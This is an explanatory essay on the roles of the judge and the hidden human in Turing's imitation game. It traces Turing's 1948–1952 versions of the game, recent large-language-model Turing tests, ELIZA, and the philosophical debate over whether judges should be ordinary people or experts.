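# Who judges, and compared with whom? The judge and the hidden human in Turing's imitation game

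## How is the imitation game played, and what does its result depend on?

The imitation game is a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and another human, both out of sight, and then has to say which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to be worth discussing. Most people now call it the Turing test. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a machine's success would be evidence that it thinks or that people are easy to fool.

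In the imitation game, a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator, questions a machine and a hidden human. They answer under labels such as X and Y, and the judge doesn't know which label belongs to which player. The machine tries to lead the judge to the wrong answer, while the hidden human tries to help the judge find the right one. Saying "I'm the human, don't listen to the other one" doesn't help, since the machine can say the same. At the end, the judge must decide which player is the human and which is the machine. Researchers' names for the hidden human include witness, foil and confederate.

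Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game in which a man tries to pass for a woman and the judge has to pick out the real woman. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He wanted typewritten answers, ideally sent over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire), so that the judge couldn't use looks or tone of voice. The judge can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem.

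In a modern version of the game, described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the judge had a split screen with one conversation in each half. The judge wrote first in both. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and neither hidden player could see the other's conversation. The software delayed the machine's replies for longer when the messages were longer, so that it didn't answer a long question instantly. After five minutes at most, the judge picked one player as the human, rated their own confidence and wrote down a reason. Judges usually had little evidence, since the median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

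Over a series of games, judge accuracy is the share in which the judge correctly picks out the human, and the machine's win rate is the share in which the judge picks the machine. The two add up to 100% because the judge must pick one or the other. If judges are right in 40 of 100 games, for example, judge accuracy is 40% and the machine's win rate is 60%.

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so experimenters often treat a win rate of 50% as a pass. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare what they read with their own idea of how people write and how machines write. A machine can fit that idea better than a real person does, so it can win 60% of its games, as in the example, without being more human than the people it competes against. The hidden humans' win rate is then 40%, because a person loses each game that the machine wins.

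### One hidden player or two

The game described so far is the three-party test, but many experimenters have used a simpler two-party test, in which the judge talks with one hidden player and says whether it is a human or a machine. In 1952, Turing described a version of the two-party test in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he saw a risk that jurors who feared the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a human would answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration".

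If half the players are machines, a juror who always answers "machine" scores 50% without reading the conversation, and no machine passes. A juror who always answers "human" also scores 50%, but every machine passes. Neither habit is possible in the three-party test, where calling one player human means calling the other a machine.

A two-party test therefore needs separate figures for how often judges call the machine human and how often they call real humans human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran such games, each lasting five minutes. Judges took GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for a human 54% of the time, and took real humans for human 67% of the time. These figures add up to 121% because they come from separate conversations, and a judge can answer "human" in all of them. It is less clear whether 54% is a good score,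 since it is slightly better than a coin toss but 13 points below the rate for real humans. Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass, but someone using the human rate as the standard could reasonably have called it a near miss.

The judge in a two-party test also has to guess what share of the hidden players are machines, and this guess can decide the verdict. Suppose a judge reads a few messages and thinks a person would be twice as likely as a machine to write them. If the judge believes that half the hidden players are people, the odds are two to one in favour of "human". If the judge suspects that only one in four is a person, the odds of "human" start at one to three and the messages raise them to two to three, so the judge answers "machine". In a three-party test the judge knows the ratio, because there is always one person and one machine.

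In the three-party test, the judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's, while in the two-party version the judge has only a mental picture of a person to compare them with. Partly for this reason, Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine. They argue that a machine that does well in the two-party test might easily pass for a human, but one that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human.

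The conclusion that the machine is indistinguishable from a human applies only to the judges and humans in that test. A side-by-side comparison can even help the machine, because it looks better if the hidden human comes across as stiff or evasive. This can't happen when the judge sees only one player.

### The machines that play

Most machines in recent tests are large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as AI models trained on large amounts of text for language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. In the imitation game, the model receives a prompt and the conversation so far, then generates the next message.

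A prompt is an input that guides a model's output, and it can assign the model a role. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, gives the example "Pretend you are a shepherd and write a limerick about llamas." In the imitation game, a persona prompt is a set of written instructions telling the model what kind of person to pretend to be. The one Jones and Bergen used in their three-party games described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

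Jones and Bergen also wrote a plainer prompt, which told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, but didn't say what sort of human to be. Both prompts supplied background that a human player would have, such as recent news and the rules of the game. They counted one model with two prompts as two players. That seems right, since any model the judge talks to is acting on somebody's instructions.

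*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a much older and far simpler program, which Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and which held typed conversations by following fixed rules. The program scans a sentence for keywords and applies a rule attached to the keyword it finds. One such rule would turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" by putting whatever follows "I am" into a stock question. The rule would work the same way with any other words after "I am", because it doesn't use their meaning. When the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

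*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of getting the original code to run again, explains that ELIZA's rules sit in a script, separate from the program, and that the script gives ELIZA its personality. In that respect, a script resembles a persona prompt. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Experimenters still include ELIZA in their tests as a weak opponent, because if judges can't tell even ELIZA from a person, a 50% score for a better machine means very little. In the two-party games with GPT-4, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time.

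Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. Users credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight in the same way, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation."

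### Whose score is it?

The judges and hidden humans also affect the result of the imitation game. Each verdict involves one machine and two people, as Jones and Bergen observe, and both people act on their own assumptions about what only a human would say and what a machine can do. The same machine can therefore score differently with other people, and its win rate also depends on its prompt, the instructions and the time limit.

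The conditions of play can also change the result. A hidden human told only to "chat normally" may write differently from one told to convince the judge at all costs. A judge with fifteen minutes can ask questions that a judge with five has no time for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the time, the number of exchanges and the required success rate as "adjustable parameters" of the test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an experimenter can also make the machine's task easier or harder by choosing a human player of a different age or with a different command of language.

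In this invented example, only the judge changes. A machine plays 100 games alongside a hidden human, a nurse called Ruth, who answers politely and briefly. Nobody learns anything from one game to the next. The first judge, Anna, chats about pets and weekends and picks whoever seems friendlier as the human. She picks the machine in 60 games. Ben, who has used chat programs for years, then judges 100 games with the same machine and Ruth. He asks both players about obscure facts and distrusts whoever knows them all. He picks the machine in only 20 games.

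The machine's win rate is 60% with Anna and 20% with Ben. Neither figure is the true one, and an average of the two depends on the mix of judges. If an experimenter recruits three judges like Anna for every judge like Ben, the win rate will be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Ben is right four times out of five, and Anna is wrong more often than she would be by tossing a coin. But because coin-tossing would also produce a 50% win rate, the experimenter might report that judges can't tell this machine from a person. With equal numbers of the two kinds of judge, the same machine would win only 40% of the time.

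Anna remains the judge, but Tom now replaces Ruth as the hidden human. He makes jokes and typing errors, and he complains about his landlord. Anna now picks the machine as the human in 30 games out of 100, down from 60, even if the machine sends the same messages as before.

The odds from the two-party example show how this can happen. Suppose that in a typical game Anna finds the machine's messages twice as likely to come from a person as from a machine. She would pick the machine as the human over Ruth, whose short replies she finds only one and a half times as likely, but she would pick Tom over the machine, because she finds his replies three times as likely. In a two-party test, replacing Ruth with Tom wouldn't change how often Anna calls the machine human. It would probably raise the rate at which she calls real people human, so a machine measured against that rate would face a higher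 standard.

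## What did Turing say about the judge and the hidden human?

If swapping Anna for Ben, or Ruth for Tom, can move a machine's score by 30 or 40 points, it matters whom Turing had in mind as the judge and the hidden human. He described versions of the game in 1948, 1950 and 1952, with different participants each time. The judge was a weak chess player in 1948, an "average interrogator" in 1950 and a jury in 1952.

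### Chess against a hidden opponent, 1948

Turing's first version of the game comes at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The players moved chess pieces instead of talking. Turing thought learning languages would be the most impressive thing a machine could do, but he believed it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible, as Gonçalves (2024) recounts in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*.

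The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes Turing's set-up for a chess experiment in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020). It needs three men. A and C are "rather poor chess players", and B operates a "paper machine", working out each move by following a set of rules with pencil and paper, as a computer would follow its program. C plays against an opponent in another room, who is either A or the paper machine. Turing expected that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and said he had done an experiment of roughly this kind.

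C is the judge here and A is the hidden human. The test is two-party because C faces one opponent at a time, and A only plays chess. Turing doesn't explain why A and C should be weak players, but his rules produced only "a not very bad game of chess". A strong A would presumably have stood out by playing too well, and a strong C might have recognised the kind of mistakes the machine made. Choosing both people to suit the machine would be a serious fault in a test of whether machines think, but Turing called this one only "a little experiment".

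The chess game illustrates Turing's more general argument that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. Once we can explain and predict what a machine does, he wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

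Proudfoot bases an interpretation of Turing on this remark. On one philosophical account of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Proudfoot argues that Turing took a similar view of intelligence, and held that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted imitation game. The judge's reaction would then be part of what makes the machine intelligent, so changing the judge would change the question as well as the score. The 1948 remark also fits a more modest view, that people's opinions of a machine vary with what they know and are sometimes mistaken.

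### A man, a woman and a machine, 1950

In the man-woman game that opens the 1950 paper, the judge can be of either sex. Turing imagines the judge asking one of the hidden players about the length of his or her hair. If that player is the man, he might claim to have shingled hair, a short women's style of the time. The woman has to help the judge, and Turing thinks her best strategy "is probably to give truthful answers".

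Turing comes closest to instructing the hidden human when he says that the woman's best strategy is "probably" to give truthful answers. The word "probably" makes this advice. He doesn't say whether she should volunteer details that a man would find hard to invent, or whether she should know what the man is likely to try. Both hidden players can brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but the judge can't demand a demonstration.

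Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers that a man would naturally give. Some pages later he restates the question with "the part of B being taken by a man", though B was the woman in the original game.

Turing then wrote his best-known sentence about the judge. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. "Average" could mean an ordinary person or the mean over many judges. Suppose four judges are each right 65% of the time and a fifth is always right. The typical judge is within Turing's limit, but the mean is 72%, which is above it. His later remarks about the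 jury suggest that he meant an ordinary person.

Turing also mentions a version without the hidden human, B. He writes that examiners already use it as a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". These examiners usually know the subject well, so they are unlikely to be average judges.

### The jury, 1952

On 10 January 1952, the BBC recorded *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a radio discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing now wanted a jury instead of the single judge, and he said its members "should not be expert about machines".

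Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the player it questions really is a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing's "sometimes" could mean half the games or one in ten, and how often the player is a man can change a juror's verdict.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot describes more rules that the other speakers drew out of Turing. The judge could ask "anything", and the questions didn't have to be real questions, any more than a barrister's are in court. The machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The woman in the 1950 game had to help the judge, but Turing didn't say whether the man in the 1952 version should help, chat normally or play a part.

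### Is 70% a forecast or a pass mark?

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at a Royal Society event. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, and an article on the website OpenMind describes the event as the time "when a machine first passed the Turing test". The claim relies on a pass mark of 30%, which follows from requiring that judges be right in at most 70% of games.

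Turing's wording doesn't support this use of the figure, because he presents it as a prediction, not a pass mark. He introduces it as one of "my own beliefs in the matter", and a few lines later he defends publishing conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the test Turing proposed from his prediction of how well machines would do in it by the end of the century. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, likewise say that the 2014 organisers mistook a prediction for a criterion.

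The radio discussion gives another reason to read the 30% figure as a forecast. Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". If a 30% win rate counted as a pass, he expected a pass by about 2000 in the paper, but none before 2052 on the radio. He might have changed his mind in the two years between them, or thought that five minutes of questioning was a much easier challenge. But the two statements are consistent even if he didn't change his mind, provided the figure for 2000 was a stage on the way to a pass.

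The pass-mark reading does have some basis, however. The 70% figure is the only numerical score in Turing's descriptions of the game, and he gives it with a time limit and a kind of judge, so this version is the easiest to run. He then makes another forecast, that by the end of the century people will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves thinks both forecasts describe the same change, one in numbers and the other in ordinary language. If so, Turing connected a 30% win rate with people's readiness to say that machines think.

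Near the end of the paper, Turing writes that the only really satisfactory support for these beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". An experimenter who recruits average judges, gives them five minutes and counts their mistakes is therefore running a test Turing suggested. A machine that wins 30% of its games would confirm his forecast, but it wouldn't follow that 30% is enough to show thought.

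### Does the man-woman game set the benchmark?

If 70% isn't the pass mark, the most likely alternative is whether the judge errs "as often" as in the man-woman game. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, argues that this game "forms part of the protocol for scoring the test". In his reading, the experimenter runs a series of games between men and women and counts how often the judges are wrong. The experimenter then runs games between a machine and a human, and the machine passes if the judges are wrong at least as often.

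A machine that wins 40% of its games beats the 30% in Turing's forecast but falls short of the 50% it would get from a judge who tossed a coin. On Copeland's reading, it passes if men fool the judges in 35% of their games but fails if men fool them in 45%. The benchmark therefore depends on who takes part, rising if the men are good at the pretence and falling if the women give convincing answers.

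The evidence for Copeland is straightforward. After asking whether the judge will be wrong as often as in the man-woman game, Turing writes, "These questions replace our original, 'Can machines think?'" The comparison is therefore part of his replacement question. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, nevertheless calls the man-woman game a "red herring". Hodges can point out that Turing later drops the comparison and asks whether a computer could "do well" or play "satisfactorily", and that the 1952 jury version has no man-woman game. But doing well requires a standard, and the comparison with the man-woman game is the only one the paper states.

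The comparison is still awkward because telling a man from a woman by text is a different task from telling a machine from a person, and a judge might be good at one and poor at the other. If the error rates match, the machine passes for a human as often as the men pass for women. The machine could still be easy to tell from a human if the men were easy to tell from women.

Experimenters have mostly used a fixed score instead. Temtsin and colleagues, who followed Copeland's reading and ran both the man-woman game and the machine game, object that Turing set neither 50% nor 70% as a benchmark. They are right about 50%, which is a natural standard in statistics but does not come from his descriptions of the game.

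### One test or two?

When the machine takes the man's part, it isn't obvious whether it should pretend to be a woman or a human. The philosopher Susan Sterrett argues in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence* (Sterrett, 2000) that Turing's paper contains a separate test for each and that he wrongly presented them as equivalent. In the woman-imitation test, the machine pretends to be a woman alongside a real woman, and the experimenter compares its success with that of men who attempt the same thing. In the human-imitation test, the usual Turing test, the machine pretends to be human alongside a real human.

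Sterrett prefers the woman-imitation test because the man and the machine both have to pass for something they aren't. A man who answers the question about hair without thinking will probably give himself away. He has to notice what he would normally say, suppress it and come up with something better. Sterrett says the test draws on resourcefulness and a critical attitude to one's own habits. In the human-imitation test, only the machine has to pretend, since the person can answer as usual.

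Sterrett points out that the woman-imitation test also uses people's performance to set the standard without requiring the machine to resemble them. The machine can use quite different methods from the men, as long as it fools the judges as often as they do. Copeland and Sterrett both measure the machine against the men's success rate, but for Copeland the machine has to pass as a human of either sex.

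The two tests could give different results for the same machine. Suppose men pass as women in 30% of games, and a machine pretending to be a woman does too. The machine passes the woman-imitation test, but it might win only 10% of its games in the human-imitation test, because judges who know that one player is a machine ask different questions. Turing doesn't say whether the judge in the woman-imitation test knows that a machine has replaced the man. A judge who still expects a man would look for signs of masculinity and could miss an obvious machine.

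Sterrett's best evidence is that Turing's machine "takes the part of A", the man, while the woman remains as B. Copeland relies on later passages. Later in the 1950 paper, Turing gives B's part to a man. In a 1951 broadcast he spoke of a computer that could "imitate a brain", without mentioning sex, and in 1952 he said the machine has to "try and pretend to be a man". Copeland concludes that Turing probably didn't intend a test in which the computer must impersonate a woman.

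This is harder to settle because Turing uses the word "man" in two senses. In the game with the woman it means a male, but in "the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man" he must mean people in general. If the later passages use the wider sense, anyone can be the hidden human. If they mean a male, the hidden human has changed from a woman to a man, and Turing doesn't explain why. Either way, the hidden human doesn't have to be a woman throughout, although the first description of the machine game is most naturally read with a woman in the part.

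### A protocol or a thought experiment?

Gonçalves thinks these disputes mistakenly assume that Turing was designing an experiment for someone to run. He finds four pairings of players in the 1950 paper: a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with a man, and a machine with another machine. In the last, a computer imitates a different machine so well that the judge can't tell them apart. Gonçalves argues that Turing changed the players on purpose, though doing so would be careless in a real experiment.

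He compares this with how physicists use thought experiments. The physicist Ernst Mach described the basic method as imagining the conditions changing, continuously where possible, and checking whether our expectations still hold. A stone falls from any height we can reach, so we expect it to fall from higher still, and eventually we can think of the moon as falling too. Turing, on this account, moves from a man who imitates a woman to a machine that imitates a human, and challenges his critics to say where imitation must fail. The exact identity of the hidden human would then matter very little.

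Gonçalves also offers a historical explanation for the hidden human. In June 1949, Jefferson gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in which he discussed the mechanical tortoises built by the scientist Grey Walter. Jefferson said that a toy tortoise might fool a credulous onlooker, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Placing a real tortoise beside the toy exposes the fake. Turing read the lecture before he wrote his paper, and the woman in his game similarly helps the judge expose the impostor. Jefferson had also claimed that sex hormones cause peculiarities of behaviour that a machine couldn't reproduce, which may be why Turing began with a man and a woman.

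This history explains much about the 1950 game, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Turing never says he took the idea from the tortoises. The human comparison was not new either, because the 1948 chess game already had a human opponent whom the judge might confuse with the machine. In 1950 Turing added a person who plays alongside the machine and tries to help the judge.

Turing's answer to the question "Why not try the experiment straight away?" fits the thought-experiment reading well. He says he is asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would. But the imagined questioner has already proposed using several judges and compiling statistics, and Turing doesn't object to the method. He also calls his reply "only the short answer", and later suggests doing the experiment at the end of the century. Gonçalves treats that suggestion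 as rhetoric, a vivid image of the change in opinion that Turing hoped for.

Proudfoot takes Turing more literally. She replies to sceptics such as the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who thinks that Turing made a technological prediction and did not propose a test of intelligence. Her main evidence is that Turing repeatedly called the game a "test" and described it as a "criterion for 'thinking'". The 1952 discussion also supports her reading. Turing said there that the jury must judge many times and that some of the players must be real people, precautions that suit an experiment somebody might carry out but that he would have had little need to mention if the game were only an illustration.

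Readers also disagree about whether a machine may be prepared specifically for the test. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to force it into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) concludes that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. That would exclude a language model with a persona prompt. But a strict ban on preparing the machine is hard to reconcile with what Turing said elsewhere. In 1952 he allowed "all sorts of tricks", and one of his sample answers from 1950 looks like a trick. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

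Turing probably wrote the 1950 game as a thought experiment that he believed people could one day carry out, and added some practical details when others questioned him. Gonçalves is right that the gaps in Turing's description don't harm his argument. They do matter to anyone who runs the game, because an experimenter has to choose a particular person to compare with the machine and can't cite Turing to justify the choice.

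### What Turing settled and what he left open

The table covers Turing's descriptions of the game from 1948 to 1952. "Hinted at" means he gave an example, some advice or a vague quantity, but no rule.

| Role or condition | Status | What Turing wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's knowledge of machines | Stated | An "average" judge in 1950; jurors who aren't experts about machines in 1952 |
| Judge's sex | Stated for the man-woman game | Either |
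| Judge's practice, motive or reward | Left open | Only a worry in 1952 that jurors would fear embarrassment |
| Number of judges | Hinted at | "A number of interrogators" in 1950; a jury of unstated size in 1952 |
| Games per judge | Hinted at | "Quite a number of times" in 1952 |
| Hidden human's sex | Hinted at, disputed | A woman, later "a man", which may mean any person |
| Hidden human's ability | Hinted at for chess only | A rather poor player in 1948 |
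| Hidden human's age, education and first language | Left open | No requirement |
| Hidden human's aim | Stated for 1950 only | To help the judge |
| Hidden human's strategy | Hinted at | Truthful answers are "probably" best |
| What the judge may ask | Stated | "Anything", in 1952 |
| What the machine may do | Stated, with a disputed limit | "All sorts of tricks" in 1952; a warning about cheating in 1951 |
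| Share of human players in the two-party test | Hinted at | The jury "sometimes" questions a man |
| Length of a game | Hinted at | Five minutes, in the forecast only |
| Score needed to pass | Hinted at, disputed | Errors "as often" as in the man-woman game (1950); a "considerable proportion" of the jury (1952) |

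## Should the judge be an ordinary person or an expert?

Turing asked for an "average" judge in 1950 and a non-expert jury in 1952, but he didn't explain why experts shouldn't judge. Philosophers who have since defended his choice worry that experts notice things that have nothing to do with thinking, while those who oppose it worry that ordinary people notice very little.

### Ordinary judges and the comparison with colour

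In Proudfoot's comparison of intelligence to colour, the ordinary judge has the most important role. A red tomato looks different to a colour-blind person, or to anyone under a green lamp, but it is still red, because the standard is how it looks to people with normal eyesight in daylight.

In her criterion for thinking, Proudfoot compares the average judge to the person with normal eyesight, and the unrestricted game to daylight. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she adds that the machine has to appear intelligent "in the actual world". She writes that a machine thinks "if" it appears intelligent in this way, rather than "only if", because Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail the game.

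One of her arguments is that Turing's design would otherwise be odd. An experimenter who only wanted to know what a machine can do could set it problems and mark the answers, with no judge, hidden human or deception. Turing's game instead measures how often the judge makes a mistake, which makes sense if the judge's reaction is part of what Turing meant by intelligence.

On this account, experts are bad judges because their knowledge changes their reaction. Turing said in 1952 that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as doing "unimaginative donkey work". An engineer who recognised how a program had produced a clever reply might, for that reason alone, refuse to call it thought.

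But intelligence seems unlike colour here. A chemist who knows which pigment is in a red paint still sees red, so nobody needs to exclude chemists from the normal observers, whereas Proudfoot has to exclude the engineer for knowing more than the other judges. The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2020) makes a similar objection in *Deceptive Appearances*, finding it uncomfortable to call the expert wrong "simply because she disagrees with the domain-novice".

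Wheeler prefers to compare intelligence with water. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted. Chemists later discovered that it was H2O, and could then reject a liquid that only seemed to be water. In the same way, Wheeler suggests, ordinary judges can provisionally identify a machine as intelligent by their reactions to it, and we can withdraw the verdict if its internal processing turns out to be of the wrong kind. But nobody has yet discovered what kind of processing intelligence requires.

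Gonçalves objects, more practically, that if the judge's reaction settles the matter, an engineer should look for the easiest way to produce it. Proudfoot replies that the three-party test offers some protection. People tend to see minds in all sorts of things, but over many games this should help the machine and the hidden human equally. Her reply works for that general tendency, but less well against a persona prompt written to match how judges expect a human to sound, since the hidden human gets no such help.

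### What experts notice

There is a simpler reason to avoid experts, which doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block points out that an intelligent machine might have a "machinish style" that a good judge would detect. He adds in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that an expert might know of problems that current machines solve and people get wrong.

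Ben, the experienced judge, distrusts anyone who knows too many obscure facts. This is a good way to find the machine, but losing to him only shows that the machine knows too much, which is hardly evidence that it can't think.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing's test rules out the tricky questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. In one example, the questioner says that John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenceless, then asks who was defenceless. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with Turing's 1952 remark that the judge could ask "anything". It would also exclude some good questions. To answer the one about Booth, the player has to understand why somebody might shoot a defenceless man, because grammar alone doesn't settle whether "he" is Booth or Lincoln.

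### How easily can a machine fool people?

Block's main complaint is that ordinary judges are too easy to fool. He was a referee at a 1991 contest at the Computer Museum in Boston, where five of the ten judges classified a version of ELIZA as human. The program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which gave it an excuse for odd replies. The organisers had forbidden tricky questions, but Block admits that he and the other referees didn't enforce the rule. He thinks this made little difference, because most of the judges knew too little about computers to think of any.

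One judge found a weakness anyway, by telling ELIZA that it was trying to make things difficult and adding "aren't you?" The program swapped "me" for "you", as its rules required, but couldn't process the added question and replied with gibberish. Somebody who knew how the program worked could have made it fail like this at will.

Block argues that whether a program fools us depends on how suspicious we are and how much we know about machines. He finds it silly to make the existence of thought depend on such things. If the public learned ELIZA's tricks, the average judge would stop falling for them. A machine could then meet Proudfoot's criterion one year and fail it the next without changing.

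Proudfoot thinks that an unrestricted game would stop such a simple program from appearing intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the machine has to survive many games against a judge who knows that one player is a machine. This reply has some support, since judges called ELIZA human in only 22% of Jones and Bergen's two-party games, and ten judges in Boston are a very small sample. But even a suspicious judge needs to know what to ask. Proudfoot reports that judges in the early contests were extremely suspicious and would rather have mistaken a human for a machine than a machine for a human, yet ELIZA's descendant still convinced half the judges in 1991.

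Block rejects the obvious remedy of requiring better judges. If the judge had to be "moderately knowledgeable about computers and good at thinking", he argues, Turing's test would define thinking by means of people who are good at thinking. We might as well ask these people directly which players think. The test would then count a machine as thinking if our best thinkers believe it does, and even they can be wrong.

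This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the test as a definition, but much less serious if the test only provides evidence. A hospital can ask an experienced doctor to examine an X-ray without defining disease as whatever experienced doctors detect, and an experimenter can likewise choose skilled judges.

Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour, given the conversation so far. Even the most skilled judge couldn't expose this machine, although it would only be looking up replies that its programmers had thought of. It would be far too large to build, which is why Proudfoot's criterion includes the words "in the actual world".

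### Dennett's probing questions

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted 2004), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that the test is strong enough to satisfy a severe sceptic, provided that the judge may ask anything and chooses the questions well. He compares it with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that has them all will almost certainly have thousands of other things too.

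A town could cheat by acquiring one orchestra, one painting, one team and one chef. This would be absurdly expensive, and the town could prepare only because it knew the list. In the imitation game, the machine doesn't know what the judge will ask. Dennett takes his example of a good question from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and it resembles the one about Lincoln. A committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Here "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", "they" means the committee. To get both right, a player needs to know something about committees, protests and politics, and a judge can invent any number of similar questions.

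Dennett's defence therefore depends on what the judge does. Anna's chat about pets and weekends covers too little to support a sound judgement. But a good questioner doesn't have to be an expert on machines. A barrister or a schoolteacher may know nothing about computers and still be very good at finding out whether somebody understands what they are talking about. Turing's ban on experts would allow a jury of barristers, which would avoid much of what Block and the defenders of ordinary judges each object to.

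### French's prepared judge

The cognitive scientist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argues that a prepared judge can expose any machine that hasn't experienced the world as people have. Before the game, the judge asks a group of people what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations between ideas, and records their average answers. The judge then asks the same questions in the game. French assumes that the group, the judge and the hidden human all come from the same culture.

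In one version, the judge asks how plausible an invented word would be as a name, from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible). A machine can't look the word up because it's made up. French thinks "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear, because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" and the sympathetic side of "ugly", but not a glamorous film star. "Flugblogs" would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, since it brings to mind "ugh", "blob" and "bog".

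French would ask 50 to 100 questions of this kind. The table uses four of his, with invented ratings.

| Name | Average in the poll | Player X | Player Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| "Flugly" for a glamorous film star | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| "Flugblogs" for air-filled bags worn to walk on water | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Total distance from the averages | | 3 | 13 |

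X's ratings are closer to the averages, so the judge picks X as the human. This takes no special insight into machines or people. Anna could do it if she had the questions and the poll results.

A machine could defeat this method by learning the typical answers. If Y in the table had answered 8, 1, 1 and 7, its distance from the averages would be zero, and the judge would pick it over X. Real people have their own tastes and rarely match the average on every question, so the judge would pick such a machine over nearly all of them. The judge could respond by checking how far people usually stray from the average and distrusting anyone who never does, but a machine could then learn to stray by the right amount.

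French doubts that a machine could learn the typical answers. Programmers could supply some associations, but a judge could always invent new words, and French thinks that only a human life would provide the rest. Peter Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body can answer such questions. His program, PMI-IR, searched the web to see how often words occurred together. The idea is reasonable because the people who wrote those web pages had lived human lives, and their associations affected what they wrote.

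A reply from French's side, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple examples because it couldn't take context into account. It also argued that a clever judge would identify even a program that could answer many subcognitive questions. The first objection was a good one against a program that counted words in 350 million web pages, but it is much weaker against a modern language model, which learns from far more text and does use context. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the matter, because a typical game of eight messages leaves little room for 50 ratings.

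Even if French is right, it isn't clear that anyone should want his prepared judge. He imagines a being like us except that its eyes are on its knees. The judge could detect it because it would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where one's eyes are. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French again argues that such questions can reveal physical differences between the players.

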